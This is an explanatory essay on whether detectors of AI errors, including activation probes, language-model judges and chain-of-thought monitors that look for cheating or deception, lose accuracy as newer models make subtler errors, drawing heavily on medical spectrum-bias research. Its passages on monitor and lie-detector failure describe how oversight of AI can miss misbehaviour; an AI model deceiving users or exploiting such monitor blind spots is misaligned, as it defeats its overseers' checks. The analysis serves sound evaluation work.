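# Do error detectors trained on weaker AI models degrade as the remaining errors become subtler?

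## What is an error detector, and what would it mean for one to degrade?

An error detector is an automatic method that labels the output or behaviour of an AI system as faulty or sound. The systems here are language models, which write text and increasingly carry out tasks on computers. They make false statements, reason badly and sometimes mislead their users, and they produce far more text than people could check by hand, so researchers and companies build detectors. To build one, they need examples of errors, which they usually take from the models available at the time. Later, a better model replaces the old one as the *generator* (the model whose output the detector checks), but the detector stays in use. It may then miss more than it used to, particularly if the remaining errors are subtle, with few outward signs that anything is wrong.

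Citation checking is a good example of error detection. Language models are known for *hallucination*, meaning statements that are false or unsupported by the source they were given, and one common form is a reference to a scholarly paper that does not exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four academic fields and looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. He then trained a classifier to separate the references that the databases confirmed from those they did not, using only features of the reference string (title length, number of authors, year and so on). For example, "et al." appeared in 22% of the confirmed references and 5% of the others. The best version of the classifier scored 0.876 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

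Suppose someone runs this classifier on a model that no longer invents papers but cites real ones, with the right authors and year, for claims those papers do not make. Every feature the classifier uses looks normal because the reference is real. To catch the mistake, the classifier would have to compare the paper with the sentence citing it, and it has access to neither. Looking the paper up does not help either. As Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, points out, a database match can establish that a paper exists but not that it supports the sentence.

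Models like this exist. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. For the frontier models among them, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. (A language model made the judgements of support, and it counted uncertain cases as failures, so the exact shares deserve some caution.)

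A different detector can catch many of these errors. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models a citing sentence together with the relevant passage of the cited paper. With reasoning switched on, all eight scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 at separating correct from incorrect citations, on a measure that weights the two classes equally. Nearly half of the incorrect citations were of the easiest kind, where nothing in the passage supports the claim. The models had much more trouble identifying overgeneralised or partly supported claims as such. Still, how subtle an error is depends on what the detector reads, because an error that is invisible in the reference string can be obvious to a checker that has the source.

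### Four families of detector

Text checkers and judges work from the generator's written output, sometimes alongside a source. Some are entailment models, trained to decide whether one passage follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Others split an answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each, which is thorough but slow. A *judge* is a language model prompted to assess another model's output, and *HalluScan* (2026) notes that it can itself hallucinate. Naser's classifier is an unusually minimal example of this type. Belikova and Rykov (2026) observe in *Mycelium*, a survey of hallucination detectors, that text-based methods have the great advantage of working even on closed models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

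Consistency checks put the same question to the generator several times and measure how far the answers agree. The assumption, as *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out, is that a model repeats what it knows, whereas its inventions vary from one attempt to the next. Naser's data fit this. When a model gave the same citation in at least two of three runs, the paper was real 88.9% of the time, against 28.6% for citations that appeared in only one run. A well-known version, *semantic entropy*, groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes

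$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of probability that falls on meaning $k$. If ten answers split evenly between two dates, $H$ is about 0.69. If all ten give the same date, $H$ is zero, whether or not the date is right. Nothing in the calculation refers to the outside world, so a model that is confidently wrong passes, a weakness that the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also notes.

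Probes ignore the wording and use the generator's *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it reads or writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used the standard form:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations at one layer for the $i$-th piece of text, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples, in this case names, dates and citations that a second model had checked by web search. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each piece of text lies along it. This takes almost no compute. On long answers from the model Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored 0.87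 on the scale that Naser used, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Probes can also screen what users type. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found them a useful complement to text classifiers for spotting attempts at cyber-misuse, though both performed less well when the type of input changed.

The last family of detectors reads the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer. The monitor is usually another language model, and it looks for signs of cheating, deception or other misbehaviour more than for factual errors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that in almost every setting it covered, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. These monitors work only if the text exposes the model's reasoning, which *A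 Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says requires legibility (a person can follow the text) and coverage (the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output).

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain an error. These counts are invented:

| | Contains an error | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
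| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of outputs that contain an error, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of outputs with errors that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. *Specificity* is the share of sound outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 85%, compared with 50% for flipping a coin.

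Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose a *threshold* above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure means little without the false positive rate that goes with it. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use *AUROC*, the measure behind the scores of 0.876, 0.87 and 0.71 above. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound output:

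$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{error}} > s_{\text{sound}}).$$

Because AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, it can stay the same while a deployed detector becomes much less reliable. If an update to the generator raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but the old threshold now flags too many outputs. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this with probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in an updated model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service handling 100,000 harmless prompts a day, that is about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

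A misplaced threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. An earlier probe for deceptive answers reportedly had a sensitivity of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, sensitivity was 73.2%.

### What changes when the generator changes

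People usually expect a better model to make fewer errors. A lower error rate alone doesn't change a detector's sensitivity or false positive rate, but it reduces the share of flags that are correct. In the table, 80 of 170 flags are correct. If the base rate fell from 10% to 1%, the same detector would flag 8 errors and 99 sound outputs, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Base rates vary enormously with the setting. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reported that 55.4% of the references the models supplied were fabricated. In published biomedical papers, an audit that Tay describes identified 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. At that rate, the detector in the table would raise about 2,400 false alarms for every fabricated reference present. Rare errors also make detectors harder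 to test. OpenAI notes that as models misbehave less often in evaluations, there is less misbehaviour to test a monitor on.

But newer models do not always err less. Naser found that fabrication fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between two generations of small OpenAI models but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two generations of Anthropic's Haiku. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared pairs of older and newer models from Chinese developers and found more fabricated references per response in every newer model, largely because the newer models cite much more.

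A new model can also change the *case mix*, the proportions of obvious and subtle errors. The 80% sensitivity in the table is an average over the 100 errors in that set, and it would fall on a harder set even if the detector stayed the same. Medical researchers call the resulting misjudgement of a test *spectrum bias*. Benchmark builders partly choose their case mix. Belikova and Rykov distinguish errors that models made in ordinary use from errors that researchers provoked and errors that researchers deliberately inserted. A detector's score on inserted errors may not predict its score on errors from ordinary use.

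Finally, a new model has different internal representations, which matters for probes but hardly at all for text checkers. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to recognise things like harmful requests and personal data, froze the probes, modified the models and tested again. When the models' weights were stored at lower precision, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. When the models were trained further by a common lightweight method, it fell that much in 43% of cases. The test prompts were identical before and after, so neither the base rate nor the case mix can explain the loss. Retraining the probes on the modified models recovered most of the lost performance, because the information was still there but no longer lay along the direction that the old probes measured.

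### Three different tests

The question "Does the detector still work on the new model?" can refer to three experiments, and people often quote results from one as if they settled what another tests.

One experiment is to apply a frozen detector to a new model's text. Naser did this by training his classifier on nine of the ten models and testing it on the tenth. Average AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.834, with a range from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. In both of his generational pairs, the newer model was harder to check, with an AUROC of 0.888 against 0.916 for OpenAI's models and 0.739 against 0.893 for the Haiku models. Haiku's fabrications became both more common and harder to spot, so errors can become subtler without becoming rarer. But two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and a change in how a model formats its references could produce the same drop. Probes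 can be tested this way too, by running the new model's text through the old model and applying the probe to the old model's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes could detect hallucinations in other models' outputs this way.

Applying a probe to the new model's own activations is a much harder test, and it is the one that Duan and Shire and Kim ran. The test makes sense only if the two models' activations correspond. A probe with 4,000 weights cannot be computed on a model that has 5,000 activations per layer, and even where the sizes match, the same position may carry different information. The probe may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to how subtle the errors are. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) addresses the mismatch by describing each activation by its relation to the activations of a fixed set of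 anchor prompts (315 in one experiment), so that the probe works in coordinates that both models share.

The remaining experiment is to retrain the detector on each new model with the same recipe. Cooney and colleagues tested four methods of lie detection on 31 models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. On lies that the models were instructed to tell, all four methods tended to do better as the models became more capable. This result is relevant to a company that collects new labels and refits its probes with every release, but it doesn't show that last year's probe will keep working. For judges, the equivalent of retraining is switching to a newer judge, and OpenAI found that more capable models generally make better monitors. But if researchers upgrade the judge and the generator together, a steady score may only mean that the judge improved as fast as the errors became harder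 to find.

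## What has medicine found about tests validated on obvious cases?

Medical researchers have known for about half a century that a diagnostic test can do much better in a study than in practice. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a study of a test must include a broad range of people with the disease and of people without it. If either range is too narrow, the test may score misleadingly well, both at confirming the disease and at ruling it out. They gave the examples of the test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood that doctors hoped would reveal cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Both tests had caused early optimism and then disappointment. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought researchers might have avoided this by studying a wider range of people and by keeping the reading of the test independent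 of the diagnosis.

The urine dipstick illustrates the effect well because a single study measured its accuracy in both clear and unclear cases. This strip changes colour in response to two chemical signs of a urinary tract infection. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) covered 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors wanted to diagnose or rule out an infection. Before any results came back, the doctors recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then ran the dipstick, and bacterial cultures determined who was infected.

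In the 107 patients who had many typical symptoms and whose doctors put the probability above 50%, the dipstick's sensitivity was 92%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 82% to 98%. In the other 259 patients, sensitivity was 56%, with a published interval of 3% to 79%. The 3% is probably a misprint, since an interval around 56% that ends at 79% should start near 33%. Either way, the two intervals don't overlap.

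Only the patients differed between the two groups. The strip, the laboratory and the definition of a positive result were the same. The dipstick also performed worse in patients with few symptoms. It could have helped them most, because their infections are more likely to go untreated than those a doctor already suspects.

Overall sensitivity is an average of the sensitivities in each group, weighted by case mix:

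$$\text{Se} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{Se}_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of infected patients who belong to group $k$, and $\text{Se}_k$ is the sensitivity within that group. If nine in ten infected patients have clear signs, the dipstick's overall sensitivity is about 88%. If only two in ten do, it is about 63%. A clinic that read the first figure in a journal and then treated the second kind of patient would expect to miss 12% of infections and actually miss 37%. The same arithmetic applies to error detectors, except that a new generator could also make errors of a kind that belongs to none of the old groups, and then no reweighting of the old figures would help.

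Neither of the dipstick's two figures is a mistake, so Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer the term "spectrum effect", meaning a real difference between groups of people. The bias arises when someone applies a figure from one case mix to another. A larger study of the same kind of patients would only make the misapplied figure more precise. With separate figures for clear and unclear cases, readers can work out what to expect from their own case mix.

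### Why accuracy depends on who takes the test

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. Suppose that a disease depends on some underlying quantity $X$, such as a person's true fasting blood sugar, and that people count as diabetic if $X$ is at least 7.0. The test gives a measurement $Z$, which differs from $X$ by some random error. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of missing a diabetic person whose true value is $x$ is

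$$P(Z < 7 \mid X = x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{7 - x}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The test misses 40% of people whose true value is a quarter of a standard deviation above the threshold, 16% of those one standard deviation above it and 2% of those two standard deviations above it. Sensitivity is one minus the average of this probability over everyone with the disease, so it depends on how many of them are close to the threshold. The false positive rate depends in the same way on how many healthy people are just below it.

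Usher-Smith and colleagues ran simulations with different distributions of $X$. One distribution had a single hump, with many people near the threshold. Another had two well-separated humps, one for people with the disease and one for people without it. When 20% of people had the disease in both populations, sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% in the first and 98% and 99% in the second. The difference therefore came entirely from how many people were borderline.

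A *case-control* study tends to produce the two-hump population. Researchers collect people already known to have a disease and, separately, people known not to have it, then measure how well the test tells them apart. This is convenient because everyone's true status is known from the start. But UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, notes that the design tends to select people whose status is more clear-cut than in clinical practice. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the patients as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy".

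The sick patients inflate sensitivity, much as patients with clear symptoms did for the dipstick. The healthy controls inflate specificity, because they lack the other conditions that cause false positives. For example, doctors use a blood marker called B-type natriuretic peptide to help diagnose heart failure, but Usher-Smith and colleagues note that kidney failure and high blood pressure in the lungs can also raise it. Healthy volunteers have neither condition, so a study that used them as controls would find fewer false positives than a clinic that tested everyone with breathlessness.

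Test sets for error detectors can have the same structure. If researchers insert blatant errors into some texts and leave the rest clean, the texts with errors correspond to the severe cases and the clean texts to the healthy controls. The controls then lack sound output that looks suspicious, such as a real reference with an unusual title or a correct answer reached by a clumsy route. A detector's false positive rate on the clean texts is weak evidence of how often it would flag such output.

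Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. In a case-control study that compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, so 78% of positive results among the family doctor's patients would be correct. In a study of the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%, which lowers that share to 50%. A doctor who relied on the first study would therefore overestimate how often positive results are correct, even after accounting properly for the base rate.

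### How large is the inflation?

To compare designs across many different tests, researchers use the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which combines sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) into one number:

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{Se}/(1-\text{Se})}{(1-\text{Sp})/\text{Sp}}.$$

A useless test has a DOR of 1, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a DOR of 16. The *relative* diagnostic odds ratio is the DOR from one study design divided by the DOR from another. A value above 1 means the first design makes tests look better.

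Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, applied this method to 184 studies of 218 tests. Pavlou and colleagues report that case-control studies overestimated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited patients and controls together. A threefold overestimate would raise a test's apparent sensitivity and specificity only from 80% to about 87%, but that would still cut its apparent number of errors by more than a third.

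Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the exercise with 487 other studies, drawn from 31 *meta-analyses* (each pooling studies of the same test). They also separated case-control studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls from other case-control studies. The last column of the table below shows the effect of each ratio on a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80% under the standard design.

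| Design | Compared with | Studies | Relative odds ratio (95% interval) | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | Patients and controls recruited together | 5 | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 90% |
| Other case-control designs | Patients and controls recruited together | 37 | 1.1 (0.4–3.4) | 81% |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | Consecutive patients | 173 | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 83% |
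| Data collected retrospectively | Data collected prospectively | 106 | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | 83% |
| Patients selected because a doctor had referred them for the test | Patients selected by symptoms | 36 | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 74% |

The largest ratio, 4.9, is the one people are likely to quote as the size of spectrum bias, but it comes from five studies in two meta-analyses, and its interval runs from a modest loss of apparent accuracy to an enormous gain. The two meta-analyses also differed, with severe overestimation for a laboratory test for one class of bacterial infection and much less for a questionnaire on alcohol abuse. Rutjes and colleagues attribute their wider intervals to letting the effect vary from test to test, which Lijmer and colleagues had not done.

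The ratio of 1.1 for other case-control designs suggests that recruiting patients and controls separately does little harm if neither group is extreme, although its interval is wide enough to include the threefold figure from 1999. If this is right, whether a test set for AI detectors is suspect depends on how obvious the errors and sound outputs are, not merely on whether someone collected them separately.

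The last row of the table bears most directly on subtle errors. When researchers recruited people whom a doctor had already referred for the test, the odds ratio was half what it was among people recruited by symptoms, and the effect was consistent across meta-analyses. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that patients who almost certainly have the disease skip the test and go straight to treatment, while patients who almost certainly don't have it are never referred, which leaves the uncertain cases to be tested. They call this explanation speculative, but if it is correct, this selection resembles what happens when developers remove a model's obvious errors and leave the rest for a detector to find.

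Early studies of a test may leave out complicated patients, which inflates the test's estimated accuracy. But if confirming the diagnosis is expensive or invasive, researchers may leave out the clear-cut patients instead, and the study then underestimates accuracy. Rutjes and colleagues suggest this is one reason reviews have found different effects of enrolling patients non-consecutively.

Some applications show larger differences. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them. A factor of 14 makes sense only on a scale like the odds ratio. They also compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, where sensitivity was 70% in a study that enrolled patients consecutively and 100% in others that didn't.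 Because these comparisons are between separate studies, differences in equipment or operator skill may account for some of the gap.

Dropping ambiguous results, like dropping difficult patients, makes a test look more accurate. In scans of the heart's arteries, calcium deposits can make part of an image unreadable. Pavlou and colleagues report that the test's AUROC was 0.93 when researchers counted unreadable results against it, and 0.96 to 0.99 when they handled those results in other ways, such as leaving them out. Builders of AI test sets face the same choice when annotators disagree about whether an answer is wrong. Discarding those answers makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test set easier.

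### Does accuracy fall when a disease is rarer?

Usher-Smith and colleagues' single-hump simulation suggests that the base rate of errors alone might predict how a detector's accuracy would change with a new generator. When they lowered the average of $X$ so that fewer people crossed the threshold, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by up to about 30 percentage points. The people who still had the disease were closer to the threshold, and the healthy people were further from it.

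Real tests follow this pattern only in part. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that looked for a link between a disease's prevalence and how accurate its test appeared. About one in three showed a statistically significant link with sensitivity or specificity. Overall, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence, but the review found no systematic effect on sensitivity. Some individual tests changed a great deal. For computed tomography scans of blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% where 25% of patients had a clot to 98% where 82% did, while specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

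The lack of a link between a disease's prevalence and a test's sensitivity counts against the simplest version of the worry about AI detectors, which assumes that rarer errors are always subtler. A disease can be rare because few people catch it, without the cases being any milder.

### Sepsis and aortic stenosis

*Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* (Agha, Yasin and AlShamsi, 2025) tested blood measurements for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on an extreme mix of cases. It compared 53 intensive care patients with sepsis to 104 outpatients who had stable chronic conditions and no sign of infection. A score built from three routine blood measurements separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.941, a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 91.3%. But 72% of the sepsis patients were in septic shock and 72% were on a ventilator,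 while none of the controls were. Because no controls were critically ill for other reasons, the study cannot show whether the score detects sepsis or severe illness in general.

Agha and colleagues acknowledged this. They estimated from other research, not their own measurements, that the AUROC would be between 0.70 and 0.79 in an emergency department, where doctors have to pick out sepsis among people with suspected infections. Their own data also suggest that the test may miss milder cases. The cut-off for calling a sample septic was 0.485. Patients in shock had an average score of 0.621, but patients with sepsis and no shock averaged 0.398, which is below the cut-off.

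The usual statistical safeguard did not reveal the problem. Agha and colleagues checked their result by *bootstrapping*, drawing new samples at random from the same patients and recalculating the score's accuracy in each. The corrected AUROC was 0.923, barely lower than the original. Resampling can show that a result does not depend on a few unusual patients, but every resample has the same kinds of patients as the original. Similarly, when AI researchers hold back part of a dataset for testing, that part contains only obvious errors if the whole dataset does.

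Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, measured the effect in an experiment with a neural network. Doctors use ultrasound to diagnose aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Screening would be cheaper if an algorithm could detect the condition from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers had electrocardiograms paired with ultrasounds from 258,607 Mayo Clinic patients, about 2.5% of whom had severe stenosis.

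They trained one network to separate severe stenosis from everything else, including mild and moderate stenosis. For a second network, they removed everyone with mild or moderate stenosis, and everyone with certain other valve diseases, so that it learned to separate severe stenosis from clearly unaffected valves. They then tested each network on both sets of patients:

| AUROC | Tested on all patients | Tested on clear-cut patients |
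|---|---|---|
| Trained on all patients | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Trained on clear-cut patients | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Anyone who developed and tested the second network on clear-cut patients would have reported 0.91 but got 0.86 in practice. The network trained on all patients did only slightly better, at 0.87. So training on clear-cut cases reduced performance very little in this experiment, and most of the apparent loss came from testing the network on an unrealistically easy task. Tseng and colleagues say the effect may be modest in this example.

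The loss was larger at the threshold the researchers had chosen. When they tested the second network on all patients instead of only clear-cut ones, its sensitivity hardly changed, from 84% to 83%, but its specificity fell from 84% to 73%. A hospital that screened 10,000 people, 250 of them with severe stenosis, would expect about 1,560 false alarms based on the 84% specificity but get about 2,630. Of the positive results, 7% would be correct instead of the expected 12%.

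The drop in specificity makes sense because the target was severe stenosis in both sets of patients, so the sick group was much the same and mainly the people without severe stenosis became harder to classify. Mild and moderate stenosis cannot explain the whole drop. Patients with these conditions made up about 9.5% of those without severe stenosis, so even if the network had flagged all of them, specificity would have fallen only to about 76%. The rest of the drop presumably came from patients with the other valve diseases that the clear-cut set left out. A healthy control group lacks these look-alike conditions, and a detector validated against spotless text could fail in the same way, by raising more false alarms without missing more errors.

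A test's sensitivity depends on which sick patients it is tested on. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* reports that an earlier algorithm for detecting moderate and severe stenosis missed 17% of severe cases and 32% of moderate ones, so its overall sensitivity depends on the mix of the two. Electrocardiogram algorithms for a disease of the heart muscle show a similar pattern. *Disease-focused evaluation of AI-ECG tools*, a reply to critics of one such study, reports markedly lower scores in a small group of patients who had the disease but whose electrocardiograms looked normal. These patients are a close medical equivalent of a subtle error, because the disease is present but leaves little trace in the recording that the algorithm reads.

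### Tests that barely change

Some tests do about as well without the suspect studies. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies of a test for the tuberculosis bacterium's DNA in spinal tissue or pus. Sensitivity was 77% (95% interval 66% to 86%) and specificity was 100% after rounding (99% to 100%). To check for spectrum bias, they removed the four studies they judged to have used separate control groups. In the remaining five, sensitivity was 80% (59% to 92%) and specificity was 99% (96% to 100%). If spectrum bias had inflated the original figures, removing those studies should have lowered them, but sensitivity rose slightly.

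This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only five studies left, the interval for sensitivity is wide enough to include a loss of nearly 20 percentage points. It is also unclear how extreme the four removed studies were, because the review's table describes the participants in two of them as people with suspected spinal tuberculosis. If those studies had realistic controls, removing them would probably change little. When Ye and colleagues removed only one study, which compared 68 patients with 92 controls and which they rated at high risk of bias, sensitivity fell from 77% to 74%.

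Still, this test's specificity should hold up even if the control group includes patients with other spinal infections or tumours. These conditions can cause the same pain and similar-looking scans, but they do not contain DNA from the tuberculosis bacterium. The sepsis score, by contrast, measures immune activity, which many illnesses can raise. A test seems less likely to mistake other conditions for the target disease when it measures something that only that disease produces.

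That protection does not extend to sensitivity. Spinal tuberculosis usually involves few bacteria, so a sample may contain too little DNA to detect, and sensitivity ranged from 54% to 96% across the nine studies. It matters whether the cases that are obvious to a doctor also give the test a strong signal. They evidently did for the urine dipstick. The link may be weaker for spinal tuberculosis, because even a patient with severe spinal damage can have few bacteria in the sample. But a specific target alone is not a reliable safeguard. The laboratory test whose accuracy Rutjes and colleagues found to be severely overestimated also detects a bacterial product, and patients with severe infections may have more of it.

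By this reasoning, Naser's citation classifier, which sees only the reference string, should lose more accuracy on a new generator's output than a checker that compares the claim with its source.

Changing the standard of truth affected the tuberculosis test's results far more than changing the case mix. In their main analysis, Ye and colleagues used studies that combined several kinds of evidence to decide who had the disease. When they used only studies that relied on growing the bacterium in a laboratory, sensitivity rose to 94% and specificity dropped to 62%. They attribute much of the drop to patients who had tuberculosis but whose bacteria failed to grow. The DNA test correctly identified these patients, but the studies counted them as false positives. Human annotators can cause the same problem when they overlook a subtle error in a model's answer. The evaluation then counts flagging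 the error as a false alarm and missing it as a correct result.

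## Why might the errors left in a better model be harder to catch?

The sensitivity of an error detector depends on case mix in the same way as the dipstick's. With two kinds of error, obvious and subtle,

$$\text{Se} = w_o\,\text{Se}_o + w_s\,\text{Se}_s,$$

where each $w$ is again that kind's share of all errors. If a new generator makes far fewer obvious errors, $w_s$ rises and overall sensitivity falls.

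Suppose a detector catches 95% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones, and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. In 1,000 answers, an older model makes 160 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. A newer model makes only 10 obvious errors but still makes 40 subtle ones. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical model that makes as few errors as the newer model, but with the older model's ratio of obvious to subtle errors.

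| | Older model | Newer model | Rarer errors, old case mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 160 | 10 | 40 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Errors flagged | 168 | 25.5 | 42 |
| Sound answers flagged | 40 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 51% | 84% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 81% | 35% | 47% |
| Errors missed | 32 | 24.5 | 8 |

The fall in sensitivity from 84% to 51% comes entirely from the case mix. The share of alarms that are real falls from 81% to 35%, but the errors becoming rarer would alone have lowered it to 47%. Someone reviewing the alarms would go from finding a real error in about four out of five to about one in three, and might reasonably conclude that the detector had broken.

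Users are still better off, because the detector misses about 25 errors instead of 32, and the share of unflagged answers that are wrong falls from 4.0% to 2.6%. This depends on the number of subtle errors staying near 40. If the newer model made 53 subtle errors, more errors would get past the detector than before, even though the total had fallen from 200 to 63.

The false positive rate may rise above 5%, because people tend to give better models harder tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that language-model judges reject more correct solutions when the problems are harder. The judges often work out their own answer to compare with the solution, and their answer contained a mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

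### How AUROC can hide the loss

Suppose that a detector's scores for sound answers follow a normal curve, and its scores for errors follow a curve of the same width, shifted upwards by $d$ standard deviations. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{Se at a 5\% false positive rate} = \Phi(d - 1.645),$$

because 5% of sound answers score more than 1.645 standard deviations above their average. In the next table, obvious errors have a shift of 2.5 and subtle errors a shift of 1. (This is a different detector from the one above, and a weaker one.)

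| Errors in the test set | AUROC | Sensitivity at 5% false positives | Sensitivity at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obvious | 0.96 | 80% | 57% |
| 80% obvious, 20% subtle | 0.92 | 69% | 47% |
| 20% obvious, 80% subtle | 0.80 | 37% | 19% |
| All subtle | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |

Between the first row and the last, AUROC falls by about a fifth while sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate falls by two thirds. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including very loose ones. At a threshold that flags 30% of sound answers, this detector would catch 68% of subtle errors, which raises its AUROC even though few people would tolerate so many false alarms. A mixed test set hides the problem further, because a detector can score 0.92 on it while missing about three quarters of the subtle errors.

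Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that models with strong overall results can perform worse on some subgroups. A neural network for spotting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1%. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by type, and sensitivity on the subtle ones was 90.0%. Subtle fractures made up only 6% of all the fractures but, going by these figures, about 4 of the 12 that the network missed.

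A second network detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.94 in patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 in those who didn't. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and it shows up clearly on an X-ray. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, an overall score would mostly reflect performance on patients who had already been treated. The network did worse on those who still needed treatment.

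### Easy errors disappear first

Errors that are easy to detect may also be easy to get rid of, because developers notice them, collect examples and train the model to avoid them. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) offers some evidence of a shift toward subtler errors. It used GPT-4o to describe the mistakes in about 305,000 wrong solutions from 15 models, then grouped the descriptions by similarity. Misunderstanding the problem accounted for 11.9% of errors by GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.8% of errors by the later o1-mini. Failure to analyse boundary conditions, such as what happens when a quantity is zero, accounted for none of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors but 2.3% of GPT-4o's.

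When one category of error shrinks, the shares of the others grow, but that can't explain the appearance of a category that was absent before. GPT-3.5-turbo may have made a mistake before boundary conditions mattered.

Overlooking a boundary case is an omission, and omissions are hard to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people and language models chains of reasoning with a missing premise, a contradiction or a fabrication, and both found missing premises the hardest to spot. A contradiction or fabrication appears in the text, but a reader can notice an omission only by knowing what should have been there.

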